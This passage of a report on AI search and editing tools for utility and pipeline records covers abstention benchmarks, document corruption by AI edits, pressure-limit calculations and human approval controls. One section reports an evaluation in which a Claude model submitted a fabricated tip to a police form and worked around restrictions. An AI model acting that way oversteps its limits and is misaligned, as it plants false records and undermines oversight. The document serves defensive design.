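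In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

A model can answer more questions correctly and still make many more errors. Gemini 4 Argon got 48 of every 100 questions right and about two wrong, and declined the rest. The published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply roughly 65 right and 17 wrong. Many people would prefer Opus 5.5 for general questions, but 17 wrong answers are a serious problem when the question is the strength of a gas pipe, because an engineer can look up a missing value but may never question a wrong one.

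The models answered these questions from memory, with no documents to search. The rates show a general tendency to guess, which helps in choosing which models to try first, but they don't measure how often a tool will guess about a plant's own records.

### When the documents lack the answer

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial RAG products on 1,000 factual questions. They collected one web document for each question and loaded the same documents into every product. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions to test whether the products would decline to answer, and asked each product all 18 three times, for a total of 54 attempts per product.

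| Product | Correct when it answered | Declined, all questions | Answered when the answer was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Google Gemini | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |

A buyer who compared only the accuracy of the answers would see almost no difference between the three products. The Gemini product also answered the most of the 1,000 questions correctly, partly because it hardly ever declined to answer.

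Do Rosario, Younes and Pires work for CustomGPT.ai, but they ranked OpenAI's product first overall. With only 18 questions, chance could easily explain the gap between 16.7% and 22.2%, but not the gap between those figures and 98.1%. The Gemini product used an older model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the result doesn't contradict the low guessing rates of Gemini 4. But the product had an explicit instruction to decline when the documents lacked the answer, and it declined only once in 54 attempts, so operators can't assume that such an instruction works.

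The Gemini product gave 53 answers to these questions, and 33 were correct because the questions concerned public facts that the model had learned in training. A model is unlikely to have learned the steel grade of segment 12, so the same habit of answering would produce far more wrong answers in an engineering archive.

Stronger models have a similar weakness. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test on scientific questions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 answered mostly from their training when the supplied documents included much irrelevant material. GPT-5.5 was good at identifying the relevant documents, but the details in its answers typically came from elsewhere. An engineer who opened the citation would find the right document and might not notice that it lacked the figure in the answer.

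The type of search also affects how often a tool declines to answer. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) reports a test on 400 questions from each of three datasets, with the supporting passages removed. A system that combined search by meaning with keyword search declined to answer 76.7% of the questions, answered 12.8% incorrectly, and answered the rest correctly despite the missing evidence. A system that searched for required words and phrases declined 82.8% and answered 8.3% incorrectly.

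The researchers think repeated failures of an exact search give the model a clearer sign that evidence is missing than a search by meaning does. A search by meaning nearly always returns something similar, such as the certificate for pump P-101B when the question is about P-101A. An operator can make the tool search for the exact equipment tag before it answers, and decline to answer if no passage contains both the tag and the value. Some of these refusals will be unnecessary, for example when OCR has misread the tag, but they send the engineer to look for the record instead of giving a false value.

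### When a record exists but is wrong

Models are much worse at declining to answer when a document contains a clear but incorrect answer than when the answer is missing. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) tested three small models of the kind a plant could run on site. Each model got the same questions with the right passages, without them, and with one altered passage. In one example, the only change was to replace a singer's name with another person's.

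Setiawan instructed the models to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. When the answer was missing, they answered no more than 1% of the questions. When one passage contained a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% on average, and the highest rate was 74.3%, for one model on one set of questions. In 63% of those answers, they repeated the false name or number that Setiawan planted. Telling them to reason step by step about whether the evidence was sufficient reduced the average only to 37.8%.

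This isn't surprising, because the instruction is to check whether the passages contain enough information, and the altered passage does. A careful person who had only that passage would probably make the same mistake. The database entry for the pipe at San Bruno, "seamless", was also complete and clear but wrong. An outdated record is no easier to detect, because it was correct when it was written.

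Setiawan also tried comparing each answer with the model's answer without documents, and abstaining if the two conflicted. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%. But on questions with good evidence, the share answered fell from 79.3% to 33.4%, and the models lost about half of their previously correct answers. The method would do even less for plant records, because the check accepts the document's answer when the model has no information from training, as will be the case for most individual pipes.

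A strict instruction to follow the documents can also make matters worse. *RAG-Stress* (2026) tested 15 systems on three sets of questions. It took questions that a system had answered correctly from memory and supplied a document supporting a wrong answer. On average, the systems switched to the wrong answer 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points more often under strict instructions than under softer ones. A wrong passage had the most influence at the end of the supplied text and the least in the middle.

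For most questions about a particular asset, the strict instruction is still better, since the model's memory is no better than the record. A separate check for impossible values can catch an entry such as "30-inch seamless pipe", but only a separate record or a test of the steel can reveal a wrong value that looks normal, such as 42,000 psi for steel that is much weaker.

### When records disagree

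If the search finds two conflicting values in the records, the tool can expose the error. However, in *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models given contradictory evidence relied on one source without comparing it with the others. Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction in every task and declined to answer, but it also tended to decline questions it could have answered.

When records conflict, a plain refusal to answer is safer than picking a value, but it hides useful information. If the database lists a pipe's wall thickness as 0.375 inches and the mill certificate lists 0.312, an engineer who sees both values can start looking for the cause, while one who sees only "the records do not answer this question" has to find the conflict again.

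Records that appear to conflict can both be correct. Segment 12 has test pressures of 680 psi from 1968 and 720 psi from 1991 because crews tested the pipe twice. Two different wall thicknesses may belong to different stretches of the same pipe. The tool should therefore show the date, location and original units of each value, and staff should rule out these explanations before they treat the records as contradictory.

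For each kind of value, engineers should write down which evidence takes priority when there is a real conflict between records. For wall thickness, a good measurement of the pipe might outrank the mill certificate, and the certificate might outrank the database. The tool can use this order to suggest which document to examine first, but a person should make the decision and record the reason. Software shouldn't settle the conflict by counting documents, because five may be copies of one. Choosing the newest is also risky, since a database entry from 2015 may be a bad copy of a certificate from 1965.

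Until a conflict between records is resolved, staff use whichever value is safer for the job. For a pressure limit, this is the thinner wall, and for a crane lift, it is the greater weight. If two drawings show a gas line in different places, the crew should treat both places as live. The database should keep both values and mark the conflict as unresolved, because a single "conservative" entry could be dangerous when someone uses it for another purpose.

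### Testing abstention by removing the answer

An operator can measure how often a tool guesses by asking questions whose answers staff have removed:

1. Staff choose 100 questions about real equipment that the tool answers correctly.
2. In a separate test copy of the collection, they remove each answer from every place where it appears, including duplicate scans, spreadsheets, old summaries and drawing notes.
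3. They leave similar records in place, such as the same form for a neighboring pipe and an older test of the same pipe.
4. They rebuild the search index and ask the questions again, starting a new session for each one so that earlier answers can't help.
5. They count every answer that supplies a value, even a correct one. A correct value means that staff missed a copy or that the model relied on its memory.
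6. They mix in 100 questions whose answers are still in the collection and count how many the tool wrongly declines.

A test for missing records is realistic when it removes the answer but leaves similar records in place. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) uses a simpler method, giving a model five irrelevant documents and checking whether it recognizes that they are insufficient. Of the three models tested, GPT-5-nano made up answers most often. The method is useful for a quick comparison, but a document about an unrelated subject is much easier to reject than a test form for segment 21 when the question is about segment 12.

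Staff can also put contradictory records in the same test copy. For example, they can change the steel grade in one of two certificates and see whether the tool reports both grades.

If the tool declines all 100 questions whose answers are missing from the records, its guessing rate on similar questions could still be up to 3%, by the 3/n rule. Asking 20 questions five times each would test whether the tool behaves consistently, but it would reveal less about other questions than asking 100 different ones, because a tool that declines a question once will probably decline it again.

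Wrong refusals matter too, because staff will stop using a tool that keeps declining. In early trials of CustomGPT.ai's product, Do Rosario and colleagues found that a third of its failures were refusals even though the search had found the answer. They combine both problems in one score:

Score = share of answers that are correct − k × share that are wrong

A refusal scores zero, and k is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a correct one, which do Rosario and colleagues set at 4. If the collection doesn't contain the answer to a question, they also count any answer as wrong, even a true one.

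Suppose that two tools each answer the 200 questions in the operator's test. Tool A gets 96 of the answerable questions right and four wrong, and supplies values for 60 of the questions with missing answers. Tool B gets 85 right and one wrong, declines 14, and supplies values for only three of the questions with missing answers. Tool A looks better on the answerable questions, at 96% against 85%. But it has 64 wrong answers in all, compared with four for tool B:

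Tool A: (96 − 4 × 64) ÷ 200 = −0.80

Tool B: (85 − 4 × 4) ÷ 200 = 0.35

The choice of k also determines when a tool should answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, answering is worthwhile only when p − k(1 − p) is at least zero, so p must be at least k ÷ (k + 1). With k at 4, the threshold is 80%. That may be reasonable for finding a manual, but a one-in-five chance of error is far too high for a pressure limit. Setting k to 99 raises the threshold to 99%.

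Operators shouldn't enforce this threshold with the model's own confidence rating. A model can give a wrong record a very high confidence rating, as Setiawan's planted answers suggest. The score is better for comparing tools after a test than for deciding whether to trust one answer.

### What an unknown value does to a pressure limit

US pipeline rules contain a good example of a conservative value. eCFR's *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline*, as it stood in July 2026, gives this formula for the design pressure of steel pipe:

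P = (2St ÷ D) × F × E × T

P is the design pressure in psi, S is the yield strength of the steel in psi, and t and D are the pipe's wall thickness and outside diameter in inches. F is a safety factor that falls as the number of buildings near the pipe rises. E accounts for the type of lengthwise seam, and T lowers the pressure if the gas is hotter than 250 °F. A pipe's MAOP is the lowest of several limits, including the design pressure and the limit from its pressure test.

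Take a 30-inch pipe with a 0.375-inch wall in a built-up area where F is 0.5. The gas isn't hot, so T is 1. The records give a strength of 42,000 psi and a type of seam for which E is 1:

P = (2 × 42,000 × 0.375 ÷ 30) × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 525 psi

Now suppose that nobody can find a record of the steel or the seam. If nobody has tested the steel, the rule sets the strength at 24,000 psi. For an unknown seam on pipe more than 4 inches across, E can't exceed 0.8:

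P = (2 × 24,000 × 0.375 ÷ 30) × 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 240 psi

If an AI tool invented only the 42,000 psi strength, the calculated pressure would rise from 240 to 420 psi. If it invented only the sound seam, the pressure would be 300 psi. Inventing both would give 525 psi, more than double the permitted 240 psi. One invented phrase, such as "API 5L grade X42, submerged arc welded", would supply both values, and it looks exactly like one from a real pipe certificate.

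Recording "unknown" would cut the design pressure of this operator's line by more than half, so someone outside the team that needs the capacity should check any newly found strength or seam record.

An outdated record can make the calculated pressure too high even when every field has an entry. The rules set F at 0.5 for a stretch with at least 46 buildings within 220 yards of a mile of pipe, and at 0.72 where there are ten or fewer. If enough houses have gone up since the last survey to change F from 0.72 to 0.5, but the tool still uses 0.72, the formula gives 756 psi instead of 525. The rules require transmission operators to keep records of each segment's current classification and how they determined it. A tool should show the survey's date next to the factor, and an engineer can compare the survey with recent aerial photographs.

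A pipe's actual values can be worse than the defaults. The rule gives furnace butt-welded pipe a seam factor of 0.6, which is lower than the default of 0.8 for a large pipe with an unknown seam. The 0.8 factor also doesn't allow for a weld that is partly missing, as one was at San Bruno. The defaults limit the harm from missing records, but they don't show that the pipe is sound.

Wall thickness has no default, so if it is unknown, somebody has to measure the pipe. An operator needs a rule like this for each important field, stating whether staff should use a default, take a measurement or stop the work.

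The database should store the missing strength as "unknown" and let the calculation software supply 24,000 psi, with a note that it is a default. If someone types 24,000 into the strength field, a later engineer or AI tool may treat it as a measured value. The default is cautious in this formula, but it is probably not the steel's actual strength.

### Testing the asset

Testing can justify a higher design pressure than the default allows. Under the eCFR rules, if staff carry out the required tensile tests, which pull samples of steel until they fail, they may use the lower of 80% of the average yield strength and the lowest individual result. Suppose the average is 46,000 psi and the lowest result is 44,000 psi. The permitted strength is 80% of 46,000, or 36,800 psi. With the seam still unknown, the design pressure rises from 240 to 368 psi. If staff can also show that the seam qualifies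 for a factor of 1, the design pressure rises to 460 psi.

Even though all the samples were stronger than 42,000 psi, the test results don't bring the pipe back to 525 psi. The rule in effect sets a lower pressure limit when an operator relies on a few samples instead of the original specification. This gives operators a reason to keep searching for the original mill certificate, and an AI search tool can help. Finding that one certificate among two million scans could save a great deal of money, if staff can link it to the right pipe.

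When a pipe's wall thickness is unknown, staff measure each length at four points around one end. If there are more than ten lengths of uniform grade, size and thickness, staff need to measure only 10% of them, but no fewer than ten. They check the others with a gauge set to the smallest thickness found. They then use the next standard thickness below the average measurement. For pipe at least 20 inches across, the thickness used can't be more than 1.11 times the smallest measurement.

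A pipe's properties are easy to check in a storage yard but harder to check on a buried line, where the pipe ends are welded together and soil covers the rest. PHMSA's 2019 rule gave operators an "opportunistic" way to collect missing material records under section 192.607, which in practice means testing pipe when crews expose it for other work. The properties include diameter, wall thickness, seam type and grade, and in some cases the steel's toughness. An AI tool could help by matching planned excavations with segments that have unknown values, so that crews take the measurements while the trench is open.

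The result from one excavation applies to other segments only if they contain the same pipe. Staff usually group segments by the manufacturer, year and specification in the records, which may also be wrong. If a measurement doesn't fit its group, staff should therefore question the grouping as well as correct the entry.

Sampling is also poor at finding a single odd piece. If each length of pipe is 40 feet, a mile contains 132 lengths. If one of them is a weak piece salvaged from another line, testing ten lengths at random has only a 7.6% chance of including it. Opportunistic digs aren't random samples, because crews dig where there is a leak, a repair or other work. A pressure test of the whole mile loads every length, so it is much more likely to expose a weak one, although it doesn't reveal the grade of steel.

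Water utilities have a similar problem with the small pipes that connect homes to the main. A utility might use AI to read old permit cards and label 20,000 of these service lines as "not lead". In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted a rule that called for water systems to check a sample of the lines they list as non-lead. The usual statistical formula for estimating a share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, gives the number to inspect:

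n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 384

Five percentage points of 20,000 homes is 1,000 homes, but finding no lead in the sample gives a tighter bound. If the utility picks 384 lines at random and finds no lead, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 0.8%, or roughly 156 homes. If it finds lead, it should look for the cause, as with a failed batch of scans, and treat the other lines that share that cause as unknown.

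Even a clean sample is weak evidence about any one house. If the only evidence for an address is an AI reading of a faded card, someone needs to look at the pipe before anyone tells the family that it isn't lead.

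## Controlling AI changes to the records

AI tools can update records as well as search them. For example, they can correct a water pipe's listed material after a crew digs up the pipe and finds copper, fill in a missing value from a scanned form, correct an entry that disagrees with its source, or update a procedure after crews modify the equipment. Updates need stricter controls than searches because a mistake stays in the record and later searches return it as evidence.

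### Why a written error is harder to find

Suppose 30 engineers each need a valve's pressure rating once over ten years, and an AI tool has a 1% chance of misreading it on the data sheet. If the tool reads the sheet again for each engineer and its errors are independent, the expected number of wrong answers is 0.3. If the tool reads the sheet once and writes the rating into the asset register, there is a 1% chance that all 30 engineers get the wrong rating, so the expected number is again 0.3.

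But an error written to the register is much harder to notice. An engineer who gets one wrong answer from the data sheet can discover it by asking again or checking with a colleague. When the error is in the register, all 30 engineers get the same wrong answer every time they ask.

The same arithmetic supports letting AI tools suggest entries. If a person checks the rating carefully before it enters the register, all 30 engineers benefit from that check. Nobody would check 30 separate answers as carefully. Repeated readings of the sheet can also share an error, so reading it again protects the engineers less than the calculation suggests.

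Many registers also don't show where an entry came from, so a rating that a technician copied from the valve's nameplate looks the same as one that a language model took from a bad scan. PG&E's "seamless" entry at San Bruno looked as reliable as any other.

### The DELEGATE-52 experiment

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how well documents survive repeated editing by AI. The three Microsoft Research scientists tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark they published in April 2026. It covers 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

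Scoring an edit usually requires a correct version to compare it with, and preparing thousands of these by hand would be expensive. Laban and colleagues avoided this by choosing edits that the model could undo:

1. They started with a real document, such as the accounting ledger of a non-profit organization.
2. They told the model to split the ledger into separate files, one for each type of expense.
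3. In a new session, they told it to merge the files into a single ledger in date order.
4. Software compared the result with the original. A model that made no mistakes would have reproduced the original contents.
5. They repeated this with other pairs of edits, each time starting from the previous result, until the model had made 20 edits.

The comparison software was different for each field. For recipes, the ingredients counted for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowered the score sharply, but writing 200 g as 0.2 kg did not affect it.

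After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%. These three models, the best at the time, had corrupted about 25% of the content on average. The average loss across all 19 models was about half of the content.

About 80% of the total loss came from a few large failures. A model would split and rejoin a document almost perfectly several times, then lose 10 to 30 points or more in one attempt. Half of the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 included at least one such failure.

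An operator who watches a tool make a few good edits learns little about how it will handle the next 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored nearly the same after two edits, 91.5% and 91.1%, but finished at 48.3% and 64.1%. The type of damage also matters, because weaker models mostly deleted content, which a reader might notice, while the best models mostly left the content in place but made it wrong.

Long documents suffered more. GPT-5.4 scored 91% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60% on those of about 10,000, or roughly 15 pages.

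Laban and colleagues also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. With these tools, scores fell by an average of six percentage points, and by three for GPT-5.4. The models often rewrote whole files when they could have used code, such as a search-and-replace command that changes one line and leaves the others alone. The researchers describe their setup as basic, so a better one might give a different result.

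The 25% figure is a poor estimate of the damage to expect in an asset register. Splitting and merging a ledger is much harder than changing one valve's rating, and edits that reorganized a whole document did more damage than local ones. Models also did better with highly structured text, and 17 of the 19 models kept Python code intact. But the experiment is strong evidence against letting a model regenerate a 15-page procedure to change one line.

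### What newer systems get wrong

Models have improved quickly at this. On DELEGATE-52, scores for OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Three benchmarks from the second half of 2026 test some newer systems, but on different tasks.

*WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 642 editing tasks in Microsoft Word. In the November results, Claude Opus 5 completed 87.1% of the tasks correctly, compared with an average of 82.8% for three people who did the same work. GPT-5.6 was second among the AI systems, at 66.7%.

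In 59 of the 83 tasks that Opus 5 failed, it produced a valid document that contained a mistake. Most of these mistakes were in the requested edit itself, such as a wrong setting. The main fault was a misplaced or unrequested change in only five of the 59. That is encouraging, but the test used simple documents made for the purpose, and the software checked for unwanted changes only where they were expected.

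*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026), also published in November, used real documents from the web and checked the text, formatting and structure outside the part the system was supposed to edit. Claude Opus 4.6 left everything else intact in 90.6% of tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 62.7%. These rates count every task, so some failures may be missing or unreadable files. Some systems unpacked the Word file and edited the code inside, which could damage the file.

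At 90.6%, 94 of every 1,000 edited documents would still fail this check. The tasks were about formatting, and a changed font is usually harmless, but the unwanted changes also affected text. In a maintenance procedure, such a change could alter a torque value on a page that nobody intended to edit.

The *DOCOPS* benchmark (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) has 210 tasks involving spreadsheets, Word files, slides and PDFs. The best system, which used GPT-5.5, completed 67.1% of them. Averaged over several setups, GPT-5.5 completed 72.5% of the single edits but 23.7% of the tasks that drew on several documents. Spreadsheets were the easiest format for single edits but the hardest for long tasks. The tested systems passed an average of 5.8% of the long spreadsheet tasks.

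A common spreadsheet error was typing a number where the task required a formula. For example, a spreadsheet might calculate segment 12's pressure limit by dividing its test pressure, 720 psi, by 1.25. If a tool replaces the formula with 576, the sheet looks the same and the limit is correct. But if someone later corrects the test pressure to 680 psi, the limit stays at 576 when it should fall to 544.

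### A false tip in a police database

An AI system can also write to an official record when nobody meant it to. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several unintended actions by its Claude models. In a July 18 test, Claude Haiku 4.5's job was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that one page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders.

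The model filled in and submitted the form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes a passage saying that Anthropic had barred the model from buying anything, signing in, opening accounts, giving personal details or sending anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

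Anthropic found the false tip in its test logs on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). By then the tip had been in the site's records for 81 days without the police knowing about it. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective acted on it, but the police still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

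The case gives no error rate for plant records, because it comes from a web-browsing test of a small model, Haiku 4.5. But a utility could easily make the same mistake of relying on a list of forbidden actions, which will always leave something out. Models also don't always obey such lists. Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that in most of the reported cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A more reliable control is to give the tool a user account that can't write to the register.

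The ten-week delay also matters, because an asset register usually has no spam filter. Software should label every entry that comes from an AI tool and compare the tool's log with the register's log every day, so that staff find an unexpected entry the next morning.

### Proposing one change at a time

In the safest arrangement, the model can read the register but not change it. To suggest a correction, it fills in a form with one new value and the page that supports it. Ordinary software checks the form, a named person approves it, and the software makes the change.

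Suppose that the register lists valve V-31, on segment 12, with a pressure rating of 500 psi. The segment's pressure test supports a limit of 576 psi, but the line can't run above the rating of its weakest part, so the limit is 500. An AI tool then finds a 2003 work order to replace V-31 with a valve rated at 740 psi. It submits this proposal:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record and field | Valve V-31, pressure rating |
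| Current value | 500 psi, from the 1974 data sheet |
| Proposed value | 740 psi |
| Source | 2003 work order, page 4, with a link to the scan |
| Values that depend on it | Pressure limit of segment 12, control-room alarm |
| Proposed by | Name and version of the tool and model |
| Approved by | Blank until an engineer signs |

The proposal then goes through these steps:

1. Software confirms that page 4 contains both "V-31" and "740 psi". If either is missing, it returns the proposal.
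2. It makes the change in a test copy and compares every field with the original. If the register has 12,000 valves with 40 fields each, 479,999 of the 480,000 fields have to be the same as before.
3. A named engineer reads the rating from the work order before seeing the proposed value, and looks for a separate document that confirms it.
4. If the engineer approves, the software checks that the register still lists 500 psi and then writes 740. If somebody has changed the entry since the tool made its proposal, the software refuses, because it would otherwise overwrite the newer value.
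5. It saves the old value, the proposal and the approval in a history that neither the model nor the engineer can edit.

The new rating would allow segment 12's pressure limit to rise from 500 to 576 psi. That increase should be a separate proposal, because raising the pressure in a gas line is a different decision from correcting a valve record.

Some fields have to change together. A proposal to convert a correct entry of 720 kPa to psi has to change both the number and the unit. If only the number changed, the register would show a false value of 104 kPa until someone approved the new unit. But if a pressure of 720 kPa was mistakenly entered as 720 psi, changing only the number, to 104, is correct.

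The tool also shouldn't merge or delete entries. If the entries for pumps P-101A and P-101B look like duplicates, it can propose a note saying so, and a person can check on site. If there is only one pump, staff can retire one entry and keep its history.

Limiting a tool in this way might make it less capable. In *DOCOPS*, GPT-5.5 completed only 13.8% of the tasks when limited to a fixed set of document tools, compared with 67.1% when it could write and run its own code. However, the fixed tools had a low step limit, and many of the tasks were long. Proposing one rating from one page is a much shorter task. The old value also stays in place if a proposal fails, whereas a failed edit can damage the file.

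### Checking that nothing else changed

Software can easily compare two versions of a database field by field. It only needs a short list of fields that are supposed to change automatically, such as the date of the last edit. Word documents are harder to compare because a small edit can alter many hidden settings.

Park and colleagues tested several ways of judging edits on 258 Word documents. Three people had also judged each document, and by majority vote they found 91 bad edits and 167 good ones.

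| Method | Bad edits accepted, of 91 | Good edits rejected, of 167 |
|---|---|---|
| Check relevant objects and settings in the file | 5 | 28 |
| Word's own Compare function | 2 | 100 |
| Compare page images, 99% similar | 41 | 27 |
| Compare page images, 99.9% similar | 7 | 46 |
| AI judge (GPT-6 Astra) | 11 | 20 |

Comparing page images is risky because a changed digit covers only a tiny part of the page. At the 99% setting, this method let through almost half of the bad edits. AI models also miss changes. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a checklist of possible formatting changes and images of documents before and after an edit. It found only 35% of the changes.

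For a safety-critical procedure, it makes sense to accept more false alarms to miss fewer bad edits. Word's Compare function missed the fewest bad edits, and its false alarms take up a person's time but don't endanger anyone. An operator can also combine it with a check of the file's objects and settings.

All of these methods except the AI judge compared the edited document with a correct version that the researchers had prepared. An operator has no such version but doesn't need one to look for unwanted changes, because everything outside the approved edit should match the old document. The engineer still has to check the new value against the source record.

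Jiang and colleagues tested their checking software by planting errors, a good method for operators to copy. They made five faulty versions of each of 36 correct documents, and the software caught 174 of the 180 faults. But 72 of the 180 were deleted or unreadable files, which almost any program would catch. It caught 102 of the other 108, or 94%. In a separate test on 128 real results, its verdict matched a human expert's 122 times, and it passed three results that the expert rejected.

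The researchers wrote a separate check for each task, so an operator can't assume that general software would do as well. An operator can test its own software on copies of 50 procedures and registers with planted faults, such as a changed digit, a missing warning, a neighboring pump's tag, or a number in place of a formula. The software should catch every fault planted in a database. If it misses some in Word files, staff need to compare those files by eye until someone fixes the software.

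### Reversing a change and everything based on it

Eight months after the engineer approves the new rating for V-31, a maintenance crew checks the valve's nameplate and finds a rating of 500 psi. The company ordered the new valve in 2003 but never installed it. The tool read the work order correctly and the engineer checked it, but the record was still wrong. The line has been running at up to 576 psi since the approval.

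Restoring the old rating in the register is the easy part. The full reversal has more steps:

1. The control room lowers the pressure to 500 psi or less before anyone works on the records.
2. An engineer approves a new change from 740 back to 500, with a photograph of the nameplate as its source. The 740 entry stays in the history, marked as wrong.
3. Software lists everything that used the 740 figure, such as the 576 psi limit, the alarm setting, two work plans and an AI summary in a risk report.
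4. Staff recalculate or withdraw each item on the list and tell the people who used it.
5. Staff update the search index and ask the tool for the rating of V-31. It should answer 500 psi and cite the nameplate.
6. Engineers inspect the valve, because it may have spent months above its rated pressure.

The software can produce the list in step 3 only if each calculated value is stored with links to the values it came from. It can't trace a number that somebody retyped into a private spreadsheet, so staff also need the log of who opened the record while it was wrong.

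A good change history lets staff reverse one change, or all the changes from one faulty model version. If a scan turns out to be bad, staff can also use the history to find every entry that relied on it. Restoring last year's backup is a poor substitute, because it would also remove every correct change staff have made since then.

Each entry in the history needs both the date the value became true of the equipment and the date someone entered it. If a crew replaced a valve in 2003 but staff did not correct the register until 2026, an engineer studying a leak from 2010 needs the first date. An investigator checking what the control room's screens showed in 2025 needs the second.

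Operators should practice reversing AI changes before they need to. In a test copy of the records, staff can approve 20 false values, let the usual calculations and summaries run, and then reverse all 20. Any false value that still appears in a search, a report or an alarm setting shows where a link to the changed record is missing.

### Free rewriting, proposals or read-only use

Some operators may prefer to avoid these problems by never letting an AI tool change anything. Others may want a tool that can edit files freely, because it saves more work. The choice depends on the type of record:

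| | Free rewriting | Structured proposals | Read-only use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the tool can change | Anything in the file | Nothing until a person approves | Nothing |
| Main risk | A change on a page that nobody checks | A wrong value that the approver accepts | A known error that nobody corrects, or a typing mistake |
| How to reverse an error | Compare versions and find each bad change | Restore one value and update what depends on it | Correct the entry by hand |
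| Suitable for | Drafts in a separate copy | Values in a register | Live work permits and isolations |

If a tool can only read the records, people have to type in the corrections, and they can make mistakes too. PG&E's staff had copied its pipe data by hand, and the three people in *WordEval* got about one editing task in six wrong. A read-only tool may also produce a long list of mismatches that nobody has time to fix. Checking 2,000 corrections at three minutes each takes 100 hours whether a person or the tool fills in the form, but the form includes the source page and keeps the old value. Changes people make themselves should go through the same version check and be recorded in the same history.

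Structured proposals are therefore the best choice for most register values. They are less suitable for live permits and isolations, where the situation can change within minutes and the people doing the work have to confirm it themselves. A tool can search those records, but the person who closes the valve or removes the lock should make the entry.

Letting the tool rewrite text freely is useful for preparing a new version of a long procedure. The tool works on a separate copy, and the reviewers get a list of every difference from the current version. If the list includes changes that nobody requested, discarding the draft and starting again from the current version is safer than asking the tool to repair it, because each further edit can add errors.

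## Organizing independent checks and repeating them over time

Every change that an AI tool proposes to a register needs an engineer's approval, but the approval adds safety only if the engineer would notice a mistake. This is why independent checks are needed, in which a person or program works from the source record without first seeing the tool's result. These checks take longer than glancing at the tool's answer, so busy people tend to approve changes without checking them independently.

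### A false report about a ship's cargo

A case from outside infrastructure shows how far people can go in acting on an unchecked AI answer. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the military had planned to intercept the ship. In their article, reposted by nuclear-news (2026), two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military planes were in the air.

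Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation. They found that an analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot had combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst had then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, the kind that military officials trust. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

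CNN couldn't find out what the cargo was, and the Pentagon did not respond to its request for comment. The account rests on four anonymous sources. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), in The Straits Times, is a report from the news agency AFP that cites CNN, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

A company's usual work-plan template can hide where a valve rating came from in the same way. The officials stopped the boarding by asking what the report was based on. Somebody should have asked that before the report went out.

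### Why people accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of its size. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested rating for each, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves. They made the first 10 correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

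| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Part of each gap arises because correct suggestions help, so wrong ones do less harm than the table implies. Rating a mammogram also takes judgment, while a test pressure can usually be read directly from the form. A short run of good answers was enough to build trust, which is worrying for operators because many software trials start the same way.

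People defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. It also reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. A records tool should therefore open the exact page with the relevant row visible, which helps more than explaining why the answer is right.

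Automation bias can also cause what *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls "omission errors", in which someone fails to act because the AI did not prompt them. An engineer who used to call the permit office before every restart may stop calling once the tool's summary has a heading for open permits.

### What hospitals learned about double-checks

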